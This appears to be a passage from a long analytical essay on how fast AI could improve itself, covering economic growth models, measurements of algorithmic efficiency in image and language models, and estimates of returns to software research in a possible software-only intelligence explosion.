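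A commenter argued for a slower path, in which somebody runs an inefficient version of the new method on a huge cluster well before anyone can run a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Developers could also combine the method with language models and human data to get useful results sooner. The commenter estimated that going from a skilled human's level at Go to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Alexander makes a related point in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, that a new paradigm may share most of its ancestry with current models, since the brain is a neural network too.

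This reply seems stronger than Byrnes's case for a jump within weeks, because his estimate of the remaining research rests mainly on his view that intelligence has a simple core. It is a weaker argument against a takeoff of a year or two, especially because so many large clusters already exist.

His view of language models has been harder to defend. In the February 2026 interview he said he had stopped predicting that they would "plateau", and that if pressed he would have to admit surprise at what they could do. He still thought they performed worse the further a task was from their training data. But the problems at the 2025 Olympiad were new, and OpenAI's model solved enough of them to reach the gold-medal standard.

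Founding and running a billion-dollar company, the example Byrnes prefers, can't be marked step by step the way an Olympiad proof can. But the Olympiad result makes it harder to assume, as he did, that language models would contribute to the new method as ordinary research tools, like a search engine. If they find the method themselves, his sudden jump would come after a period in which AI had already been speeding up AI research, in a world much less like the unprepared one he describes.

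## Economic models of gradual automation since 2017

Economists who studied the question from 2017 onward assumed that machines take over human work one task at a time, as they have since the Industrial Revolution, whereas Byrnes expects one new method to do nearly everything at once. The economists asked when gradual automation would make growth accelerate without limit. The answer depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much the tasks left to people slow down the rest.

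### The research equation

Most of these models build on an equation that Ord traces to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, usually at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Each time A doubles, the growth rate a fixed team can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

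When β is above zero, sustaining exponential growth requires a growing number of researchers. Jones suggested that technology had made the increase in researchers possible by allowing the population to grow.

AI could supply the extra researchers much faster. Suppose AI does all the research, and A measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power. Doubling A then doubles the research labour the same chips can provide, so L is proportional to A. The equation becomes dA/dt = k·A^(1+λ−β), which is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. A grows faster than exponentially if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

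### Measuring how fast ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results in several fields. Their best-known example is computer chips, where doubling transistor density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by adding up the research spending of about 40 chip companies and equipment makers and dividing it by the wages of highly skilled workers. Research effort rose by about 7 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, while chip density kept growing by about 35 percent a year. Assuming λ = 1, β is 7/35, or 0.2. Their estimates of the industry's total increase in research effort range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending they count.

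A β of 0.2 is low, so the 18-fold increase is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it looks. Chips became about three million times denser over the period, so each doubling of density made the next only about 15 percent harder. If the researchers had been software running on those chips, and had done twice as much work after every doubling, each doubling would have taken 0.57 times as long as the one before. Yudkowsky could not make this calculation from his figures on Intel in 2013.

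In the American economy as a whole, by contrast, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting rise in productivity growth, which gives a β of more than 3. At that β, even if research labour doubled whenever productivity did, each doubling of productivity would take more than four times as long as the last. Most of the crops studied had a β between 2.5 and 7.

Their cases did not include AI software, so these figures don't show which field it resembles. The estimate for chips may also be too low, because contributions from other fields, such as materials science, improve chips without counting as chip research. If these contributions grew over time, they would hide some of the rising difficulty.

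### The tasks that machines cannot do

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) divides production and research into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The model's result depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more output from one task can make up for less from another. When this elasticity is below 1, the tasks are "weak links", and the slowest ones limit total output.

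Suppose a research project has ten equally important tasks, with one person working on each, and machines take over nine of them. The project's total output, starting from 1, is then:

| Machine output on each of the nine tasks, compared with a person's | Total with an elasticity of ½ | Total with an elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 63 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 501 |
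| Unlimited | 10 | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of ½, the project behaves like a job with ten equally long steps that people have to do in order. Even if nine steps take no time, the job still takes a tenth as long as it did originally.

The nine people whose tasks have been automated can help with the tenth task. If all ten can share it without getting in one another's way, the ceiling rises from 10 to 100. If machines then take over most of that task too, leaving the ten people with 1 percent of the original work, the ceiling rises to 10,000. So once machines are fast, giving them more of the remaining work achieves far more than making them even faster.

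Aghion and colleagues found the same pattern in their model of research. With weak links, a single burst of automation raises the level of technology but usually doesn't change its long-run growth rate. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is permanently faster but steady. In a similar simulation of production, machines end up doing nearly everything, yet workers still receive about two-thirds of all income because their few remaining tasks are essential and expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a rising share of the economy.

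Growth can explode without complete automation if the elasticity is 1. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do and b the share of research tasks, and let λ be 1. In simplified form, the condition for output to reach infinity at a finite date is

b > (1 − a)·β

(The published proof contained an error. The economist Philip Trammell supplied a correct one, and Charles Jones later posted another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.)

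If β is 3, close to the figure for the American economy, machines that do all the research must also do more than two-thirds of production. This fits a wider review by Trammell and Korinek, which found that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it.

Some obstacles to faster growth would remain even if machines did everything. Aghion and colleagues pointed out that an AI may cope better than human researchers with the amount of existing knowledge to master, but it would be searching for the same ideas, and the easy ones may already have been found. Physical limits could matter too. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but thermodynamics limits how efficient power plants can get, and economic growth has not accelerated. Charles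 Jones similarly noted in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

This is better evidence against an explosion of economic output than against an intelligence explosion, because computing did improve enormously and the weak links were elsewhere in the economy. In one of the 2017 examples, an AI's cognitive ability grows without limit while output barely responds, because production also needs physical work. Output explodes only if the AI can make physical work radically more productive as well. An intelligence explosion is limited by the weak links in AI research, which are fewer and may be easier to automate.

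### Davidson's 2023 forecast

Tom Davidson turned these ideas into a forecast for AI in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a draft report he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and announced in January 2023. The argument goes as follows:

1. What an AI can do depends on its effective compute, which is the computing power that went into training it multiplied by algorithmic efficiency in training. Algorithms that are twice as efficient count the same as twice as many chips.
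2. Some amount of effective compute is enough to train an AI that could do 20 percent of human tasks, weighted by economic value. A larger amount is enough for one that could do all of them.
3. As AI becomes more useful, companies spend more on training it and on research into chips and algorithms.
4. AI does a growing share of that research, so effective compute rises faster and AI crosses the rest of the gap sooner.

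As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the gap is 10,000-fold. Suppose also that each year spending on training triples, chips give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 10.5-fold a year and crosses the gap in just under four years. If AI researchers double the pace of progress in chips and algorithms, it takes about two and a half years.

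In 2023, Davidson estimated that takeoff would last about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the assumptions and see how the forecast changes.

The width of the gap matters a great deal. In the made-up example, narrowing it from 10,000-fold to 100-fold halves the time. Yudkowsky's argument about chimpanzees and humans implied that the gap is narrow, while Christiano's reply implied that it is wide. Davidson put numbers on the disagreement, but nobody could measure the gap before AI had crossed it.

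Davidson was also less sure of rapid economic growth than a three-year takeoff might suggest. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reports that in 2021 he tentatively gave a 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century if people develop sufficiently advanced AI. He defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, which would double it in under three years.

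Critics thought Davidson's model left out too much that could slow AI down. Trent Kannegieter, with Davidson's encouragement, published five independent arguments for longer timelines. Byrnes would reject the model's first step because he expects a new method to matter more than effective compute. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes the common assumption that each doubling of researchers helps by the same proportion, however many there already are.

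Weak links are also hard to model. *GATE* (2025), a later simulation of AI automation, uses a single fixed number for how well AI labour can replace human labour, but acknowledges that the real pattern is probably much more complex and will change over time. It also leaves out rules that could reserve certain jobs, such as lawyer and judge, for people. Because of such rules, an AI that could do 20 percent of tasks may do far less in practice.

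### Feedback between software, chips and the economy

Davidson returned to the question with three economists in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The paper models the economy as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better software and chips each speed up research on both, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

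A stripped-down version with only software and chips shows why the combination matters. The amount of AI labour is the efficiency of the software multiplied by the computing power of the chips. Let f be the share of research tasks that AI does in each field. With λ and the elasticity both equal to 1, growth explodes if

f(software)/β(software) + f(chips)/β(chips) > 1

Suppose β is 1.25 for software, an invented figure, and 0.2 for chips, as Bloom and colleagues found. If AI does all software research and no chip research, the sum is 1/1.25 = 0.8 and progress slows down. If AI also does 5 percent of chip research, the sum rises by 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 to 1.05 and growth explodes. This small share adds so much because ideas for improving chips have been getting harder to find only slowly, which makes β low.

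The full model also includes the wider economy. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by Davidson and his co-authors in World Commerce Review, automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

The economic loop may already be operating in individual companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that as an AI company grows, it can buy more chips and data without driving up their prices much. It can use them to build better AI and grow further, long before the effect is noticeable in national output.

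The 13 percent threshold seems to contradict *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which concludes that growth could become ten times faster only with full automation. The difference comes largely from bottlenecks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1 and the share of automated tasks stops rising, growth cannot explode, whether that share is 13 percent or 90 percent. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation keeps advancing fast enough.

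In the ten-task project, for example, the ceiling rose from 100 to 10,000 when the share of work left to people fell from a tenth to a hundredth. But in the 2017 model, automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year produced only steady growth. For growth to keep accelerating, automation must either accelerate too or cover every task. The two papers therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest.

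Better AI might well speed up automation, but there is little evidence on how much. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson and Korinek, call the evidence indirect. They say nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

The two-field formula also leaves out the years needed to manufacture better hardware, so it can show that a feedback loop through chips would accelerate, but not how soon.

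## How fast algorithms have improved, and why

Bloom and colleagues measured how quickly ideas for improving chips get harder to find, but they didn't do this for AI software. Doing so requires knowing how fast the software has been improving.

The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation it takes to reach a given level of performance. Suppose it takes 1,000 chips one month to train a model that scores 70 percent on some test, and a year later a better method can do it with 500 of the same chips in a month. The computation required has halved, so algorithmic efficiency in training has doubled. Halving the computation every six months would raise efficiency fourfold in a year, and halving it every four months would raise efficiency eightfold.

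OpenAI used about the same amount of computation to train GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In a 2026 review of the evidence, Epoch AI calculates from this comparison that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year.

### Measurements up to 2024

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected figures of this kind for the foom debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published them. According to MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, the purpose was to shed light on the returns Yudkowsky had written about that year. Where possible, Grace used contests run on fixed hardware. Elsewhere she took a field's total progress and subtracted the part that faster computers would explain.

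Progress varied widely across problems. SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, got 5 to 15 percent better a year in competitions, a rate that would take roughly 5 to 14 years to double performance. Some programs for planning and scheduling problems doubled in speed about every year. In chess, Go and physics simulations, software accounted for around half of the improvement. Grace estimated that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. She warned that her sample probably overstates algorithmic progress, because people notice and measure the problems where progress is fast.

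Grace suggested that if algorithms reliably take six months to five years to become twice as good, an intelligence explosion might take about that long, though superhuman researchers could be quicker. Most improvements were small, and progress looked smooth from year to year, which fitted Hanson's view of innovation better than Yudkowsky's.

Neural networks were a small part of Grace's survey. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computation later designs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They trained about a dozen of these designs and counted the arithmetic operations each used to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same computation about 11 times cheaper over those seven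 years.

That figure depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how much a network adjusts during training, and this alone often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

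The choice of target can matter even more. An old design can often reach an easy target with a little extra computation, so later designs save little, but it may need an enormous amount to reach a hard one. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used data on more than a hundred networks to fit a formula that predicts a network's accuracy from its computation, training images and year of publication, instead of picking a single target. The computation required halved every nine months on average. When they applied the formula to fixed targets, the halving time was 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy and less than a month for 88 percent.

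In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach, comparing how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predict the next word in standard collections of text. Their formula treats each year's better software as an increase in the effective size of a model and the effective amount of text it is trained on. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. Extended over nine years, such a trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They never directly observed a gain even half that large, because nobody had trained an early design with close to modern levels of computing power.

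The formula also wrongly assumes that every developer's software is equally good at any given date. If the developers with the best software also train the largest models, it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from software and how much from model size. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and Epoch AI says true growth might be up to nine times slower.

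### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most tests for language models become too easy within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 tests on a common scale. It gives each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score, choosing the values that best reproduce 1,324 actual results. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take.

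To separate software from computing power, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models differ in size and computation but share the same methods and data. On average, multiplying the computation by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e) raised capability by 0.168 units. Among the leading models, capability rose by another 0.297 units a year that extra computation could not explain. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore

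e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

which is a halving about every four and a half months. The choice of family makes a big difference, though. The two older families imply a four- or fivefold gain a year and the newest implies twentyfold.

Inferring a trend from a graph of model releases can be very misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain would give a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

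Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 and 2025 studies, also wrote Epoch AI's review. His best guess is a tenfold gain a year, including gains from post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason at length. He adds that he might give a different number on another day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Time for the required training computation to halve | Stated range |
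|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition since 2012 | 9 months | 4 to 25 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language models on 38 tests | 4.6 months | 2 months to no improvement at all |
| Epoch AI | Language models, including post-training | 3.6 months | 2 to 12 months |

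Official and policy documents show the same spread. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a gain of 2- to 6-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3- to 60-fold.

The shorter halving times further down the table are not good evidence that progress has sped up, because the estimates cover different systems, use different methods and have ranges that mostly overlap. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested for a change of pace within their own data. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but most of the other dividing years they tried showed little difference. They did not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up.

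### Gains that grow with computing power

All these estimates are based on the assumption that better software improves small and large training runs by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain.

They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They took a small Transformer, the design behind current language models, swapped individual parts for alternatives, including older ones, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same error. Most changes mattered little:

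| Newer component | Saving in training computation |
|---|---|
| Better placement of the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting the network during training | 1.67-fold |
| A new way to represent the order of words | 1.44-fold |
| A new formula for the network's artificial neurons | 1.17-fold |
| A new schedule for the size of the adjustments | Less than 1.05-fold |

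The combined savings were also smaller than the product of the separate ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared a complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, the main earlier design, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage for the Transformer, but they measured only a 7.9-fold advantage in their small experiments. They suggest that an old part may do worse in a new system than in its original one. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they could not test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

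The missing gains appeared when they trained both designs at a range of sizes. Part of a model's prediction error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. They fitted curves for the rest, where C is the number of operations used in training:

Transformer: error = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: error = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Ten times as much computation reduces the Transformer's error by 19 percent but the LSTM's by only 14 percent. The gap therefore widens as training runs get larger. Using these rounded curves, the same invention looks like this at different scales:

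| Operations used to train the Transformer | Error it reaches | Operations an LSTM needs for the same error | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 3.5 | 6 × 10^15 | 6-fold |
| 10^17 | 2.3 | 4 × 10^18 | 37-fold |
| 10^19 | 1.5 | 2 × 10^21 | 220-fold |
| 10^21 | 0.96 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1,300-fold |

Both designs stay the same from the top row to the bottom one. The Transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so it would seem a useful refinement to a researcher with a small computer and a revolution to one with a data centre.

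Gundlach and colleagues found one other change that helps mainly at large scale. In 2020 the standard advice to developers with a larger budget was to spend most of it on a larger model. In 2022 DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. The choice of rule makes little difference for modest training runs but matters more as runs get larger.

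For a typical notable model of 2023, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The change from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7 and everything else 2.6. The total equals 11.7 doublings, and the first two changes account for about 10.4 of them, or 88 percent.

This result comes from very small experiments. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, and the 2023 figure requires extending the curves by about five powers of ten. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them for large runs as they have spent on Transformers. If the difference between the two slopes is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. The two changes account for most of the gain throughout this range, so there is better evidence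 for their large share than for the size of the total.

### If computing power stopped growing

An example from Gundlach and colleagues shows why this matters for a feedback loop. A company trains a series of models with the same modern design, and its computing power grows about fourfold a year. Its efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. The apparent progress comes entirely from using an old discovery on a larger scale, and it would end as soon as the company's computing power stopped growing.

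In a software-only intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays about the same by definition. The historical rate of algorithmic progress could then be a poor guide, because it includes gains that depended on ever larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of 10^16 operations, algorithms may have become only 20 times more efficient in about a decade, which would mean the compute needed halved roughly every 28 months. Moore's law would give a 32-fold improvement over ten years.

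Developers could still make progress by finding many improvements that work at every scale, or by finding another design whose advantage grows with scale. Such a design could produce a sudden jump. When the Transformer appeared in 2017, training runs were too small to get its full benefit, so the gain arrived gradually over several years. A company that found a comparable improvement today would already have enough computing power to get most of the gain at once.

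Finding it may be difficult, since an idea that works very well at large scale can look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small test. There is a separate dispute over how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back automated researchers. Ho suspects that large gains without more training computation are hard to find, because otherwise people would probably have found them already. This is a reasonable inference about human researchers, who have had little need to look while computing power was growing so fast, but it is weaker evidence about what millions of AI researchers could find.

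### Better data

If algorithms became ten times more efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, from 2019. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with the two models' designs, which do not look very different. The training data changed much more. Developers of early language models used roughly filtered web pages, while developers of later models select, clean and rewrite text and generate much of it with other models.

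Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same images, so none of their 44-fold gain came from better data. The overall estimates for language models, however, include gains from both better data and better algorithms. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data explains most of the measured gains, especially in the years around 2023. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have started to matter more, including new designs from DeepSeek and Google and the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. That success also depends partly on data, because a model can learn this way only if some of its attempts succeed, and models trained on good text succeed often enough to get started.

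Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a publicly available model-building recipe and text collection. They then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. In the largest training runs, which used 10^19 operations, six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

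The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. That is far less than the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the two separate gains, and little more than the gain from data alone. So in terms of computation saved, the two kinds of improvement overlap heavily. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern for parts of the model, which is a good reason to distrust any total reached by multiplying separate gains.

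Patel and Han did not conclude that work on models was unimportant. Much of that work keeps very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments cannot show. Careful selection of text may also matter more for small models, because large ones have room to learn from nearly everything. The experiments left out reinforcement learning and text written by AI, which Patel and Han think produced many of the gains of the past two years.

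If data is the main source of progress, the chip-based objection to a software-only explosion is weaker, because people can improve data without larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that AI became much more capable in the year before its review without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Patel and Han report the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could be good at improving data. They could train small models on different selections of text and keep the selection that works best.

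However, selecting better text from a fixed collection can't produce gains indefinitely. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can produce their own training data, because a computer can check whether an answer is right. Biology and many ordinary jobs give slower and less reliable feedback. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines a difficult case in which AI needs huge numbers of examples of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. It argues that such shortages are likely to slow an intelligence explosion but unlikely to stop it from accelerating. AI research consists largely of programming and measurable experiments, so a loop confined to it would face a milder data problem,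 though the resulting abilities might be much stronger in some fields than in others.

### Training and running

Almost every figure so far concerns the computation needed to train a model. A feedback loop also depends on the computation needed to run the model, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can run on a given number of chips. Hernandez and Brown measured training because they wanted to know which systems people could build, and cared less about the computation needed to use them.

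The same improvement can reduce the computation needed to train a model and to run it by very different amounts. DistilBERT, an early small language model, was trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network, and took about 3 percent as much computation to train. That is a 33-fold gain in training, but only about a 1.7-fold gain in running if the computation needed to run a model is proportional to its number of parameters. The training figure also leaves out the computation used to train BERT, even though DistilBERT depended on it.

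Developers can trade efficiency in training for efficiency in use, or the reverse. They can train a small model on far more text until it matches a larger one, which takes more training computation than necessary but saves computation every time somebody uses the model. Patel and Han say that leading models are now trained on up to 100 times as much text for their size as the Chinchilla rule recommends. With reasoning models, developers make the opposite trade. Epoch AI estimates that the first ones matched ordinary models trained with about ten times as much computation. However, they take much more computation to run because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

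Prices give some indirect evidence about running costs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes another study by Gundlach and co-authors, *Price of Progress*, which estimated efficiency gains from the falling price of AI. It looked only at openly available models to remove the effects of competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices to remove the effects of cheaper hardware. The remaining gain was around threefold a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold. Both figures are close to the older estimates for training, but the agreement may be partly luck, since neither measures the same thing as those estimates.

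Uncorrected prices can greatly overstate how much algorithms have improved. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest in which the cost of training an image-recognition network to a set accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. By their count, the number of operations needed to reach it had fallen only about tenfold. The rest of the savings came from cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of the hardware.

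The distinction affects how quickly a workforce of AI researchers could grow. Chan and colleagues write that once AI does all the research, even the present pace of efficiency gains would enlarge that workforce 100-fold within months or years. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, a 100-fold increase takes two years, and if it rises threefold, a little over four. But this holds only if the gains reduce the cost of running AI. Gains in training would instead give the company more capable researchers for the same training budget.

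### What the record says about a feedback loop

The evidence partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson on whether progress comes in large lumps. One design change, the switch to the Transformer, accounts for 72 percent of the doublings that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. That is much closer to the few big insights Yudkowsky expected than to Hanson's thousands of small ones. Yet the graph of progress looks smooth, because the Transformer became more valuable each year as computing power grew. A smooth curve is therefore weaker evidence of many small innovations than it appeared in 2013.

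Google published the Transformer and other developers adopted it, so Google gained no lasting lead from it, which supports Hanson's position on locality. But the companies with the largest computers gained the most from it, so an idea that everyone knows can still widen the gap between large and small developers.

None of the studies shows AI improving itself faster and faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues did find that the capabilities of leading models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, but they link the speedup to reasoning models, a new method that people developed. Their test also wrongly detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time, on average, in simulations that had none. Even a real acceleration would not be enough to establish that a feedback loop caused it.

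The largest gap in the record is the lack of a good measure of research effort. Without one, a steady rise in efficiency does not show how fast ideas are getting harder to find. Hernandez and Brown note that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, so the steady trend they measured required much more money at the end than at the beginning. But investment is a crude proxy for research effort, and the efficiency figures do not include the number of researchers.

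Computing power grew at the same time, which could raise or lower estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Researchers achieved more than earlier estimates assumed if efficiency has been rising tenfold a year instead of threefold, but less if much of the rise came from larger training runs. Ho thinks a software-only explosion is less likely than he did before reviewing the evidence, but does not rule it out. He suggests repeating the ablation experiments with much more computing power and studying how software progress changes when researchers run short of it.

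## The software-only intelligence explosion, 2025

Once AI can do AI research, a company can expand its research effort without hiring anyone or buying a chip. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the moment when AI becomes able to do every task in AI research, and suppose that the stock of chips then stops growing. They argue that progress could still accelerate:

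1. Training a leading AI system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can run a very large number of copies.
2. The copies do research and find better software.
3. With better software, the same chips provide more research labour.
4. The easiest improvements go first, so each further one takes more work to find.
5. If the labour grows faster than the work required, progress keeps speeding up.

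Shulman described much the same loop for brain emulations in 2008, but he had no data on the fourth step. The argument doesn't require a sudden leap in ability, so someone who agrees with Christiano that AI improves smoothly can still accept it.

AI systems could do the work of millions of researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a stated range of 2 million to 200 million.

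This estimate assumes that an expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's models. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such systems may have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, though that number would rise as the software became more efficient.

### When the loop speeds up

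Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a simple example. A company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers, and after the next doubling they can run four. What happens next depends on how many papers each doubling takes:

| | Papers needed for each doubling | Researchers at work | Length of each doubling (months) |
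|---|---|---|---|
| Work triples each time | 2, 6, 18 … | 1, 2, 4 … | 2, 3, 4.5 … |
| Work rises by half each time | 2, 3, 4.5 … | 1, 2, 4 … | 2, 1.5, 1.1 … |

Improvements get harder to find in both rows. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows. In the second, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eight months. Between the two cases, when each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, growth is steadily exponential.

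The research equation, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β), leads to the same condition. If L is proportional to A, it becomes the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β (Ord calls this exponent r). Progress accelerates if r, defined here as λ/β, is above 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

In the example, output is proportional to the number of researchers, so λ is 1. If the work triples with each doubling, then 2^β = 3, so β is about 1.58 and r is about 0.63. If the work rises by half instead, β is about 0.58 and r is about 1.71.

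The condition is useful because r also describes research by humans, so researchers can try to measure it before AI does all the research. If research effort and software both grow at steady rates, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort.

Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that full automation has cut the first doubling time to one month. With λ at 1 and r at 0.7, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They put this in the same range as the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems, part of which came from more and better chips. With r at 3, the doublings take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the software level in the equation becomes infinite in under three months.

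If software improves by reducing the compute needed to run AI, L rises in proportion to A. But gains in training efficiency make the researchers more capable instead of more numerous. Nobody knows how many extra researchers that added capability is worth, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption that L still rises in proportion "potentially questionable".

### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to compare the growth of effort with the growth of results, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips. The estimate is rough because this method ignores random variation and doesn't measure how uncertain the result is.

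Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises a 2024 study in which Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used more careful statistics to estimate r for several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. Its developers test each proposed change and measure how much it raises the program's rating. The researchers calculated how much extra computing time would have produced the same gain, and used the number of tests as the measure of research effort. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the data are also consistent with a true value slightly above 1.

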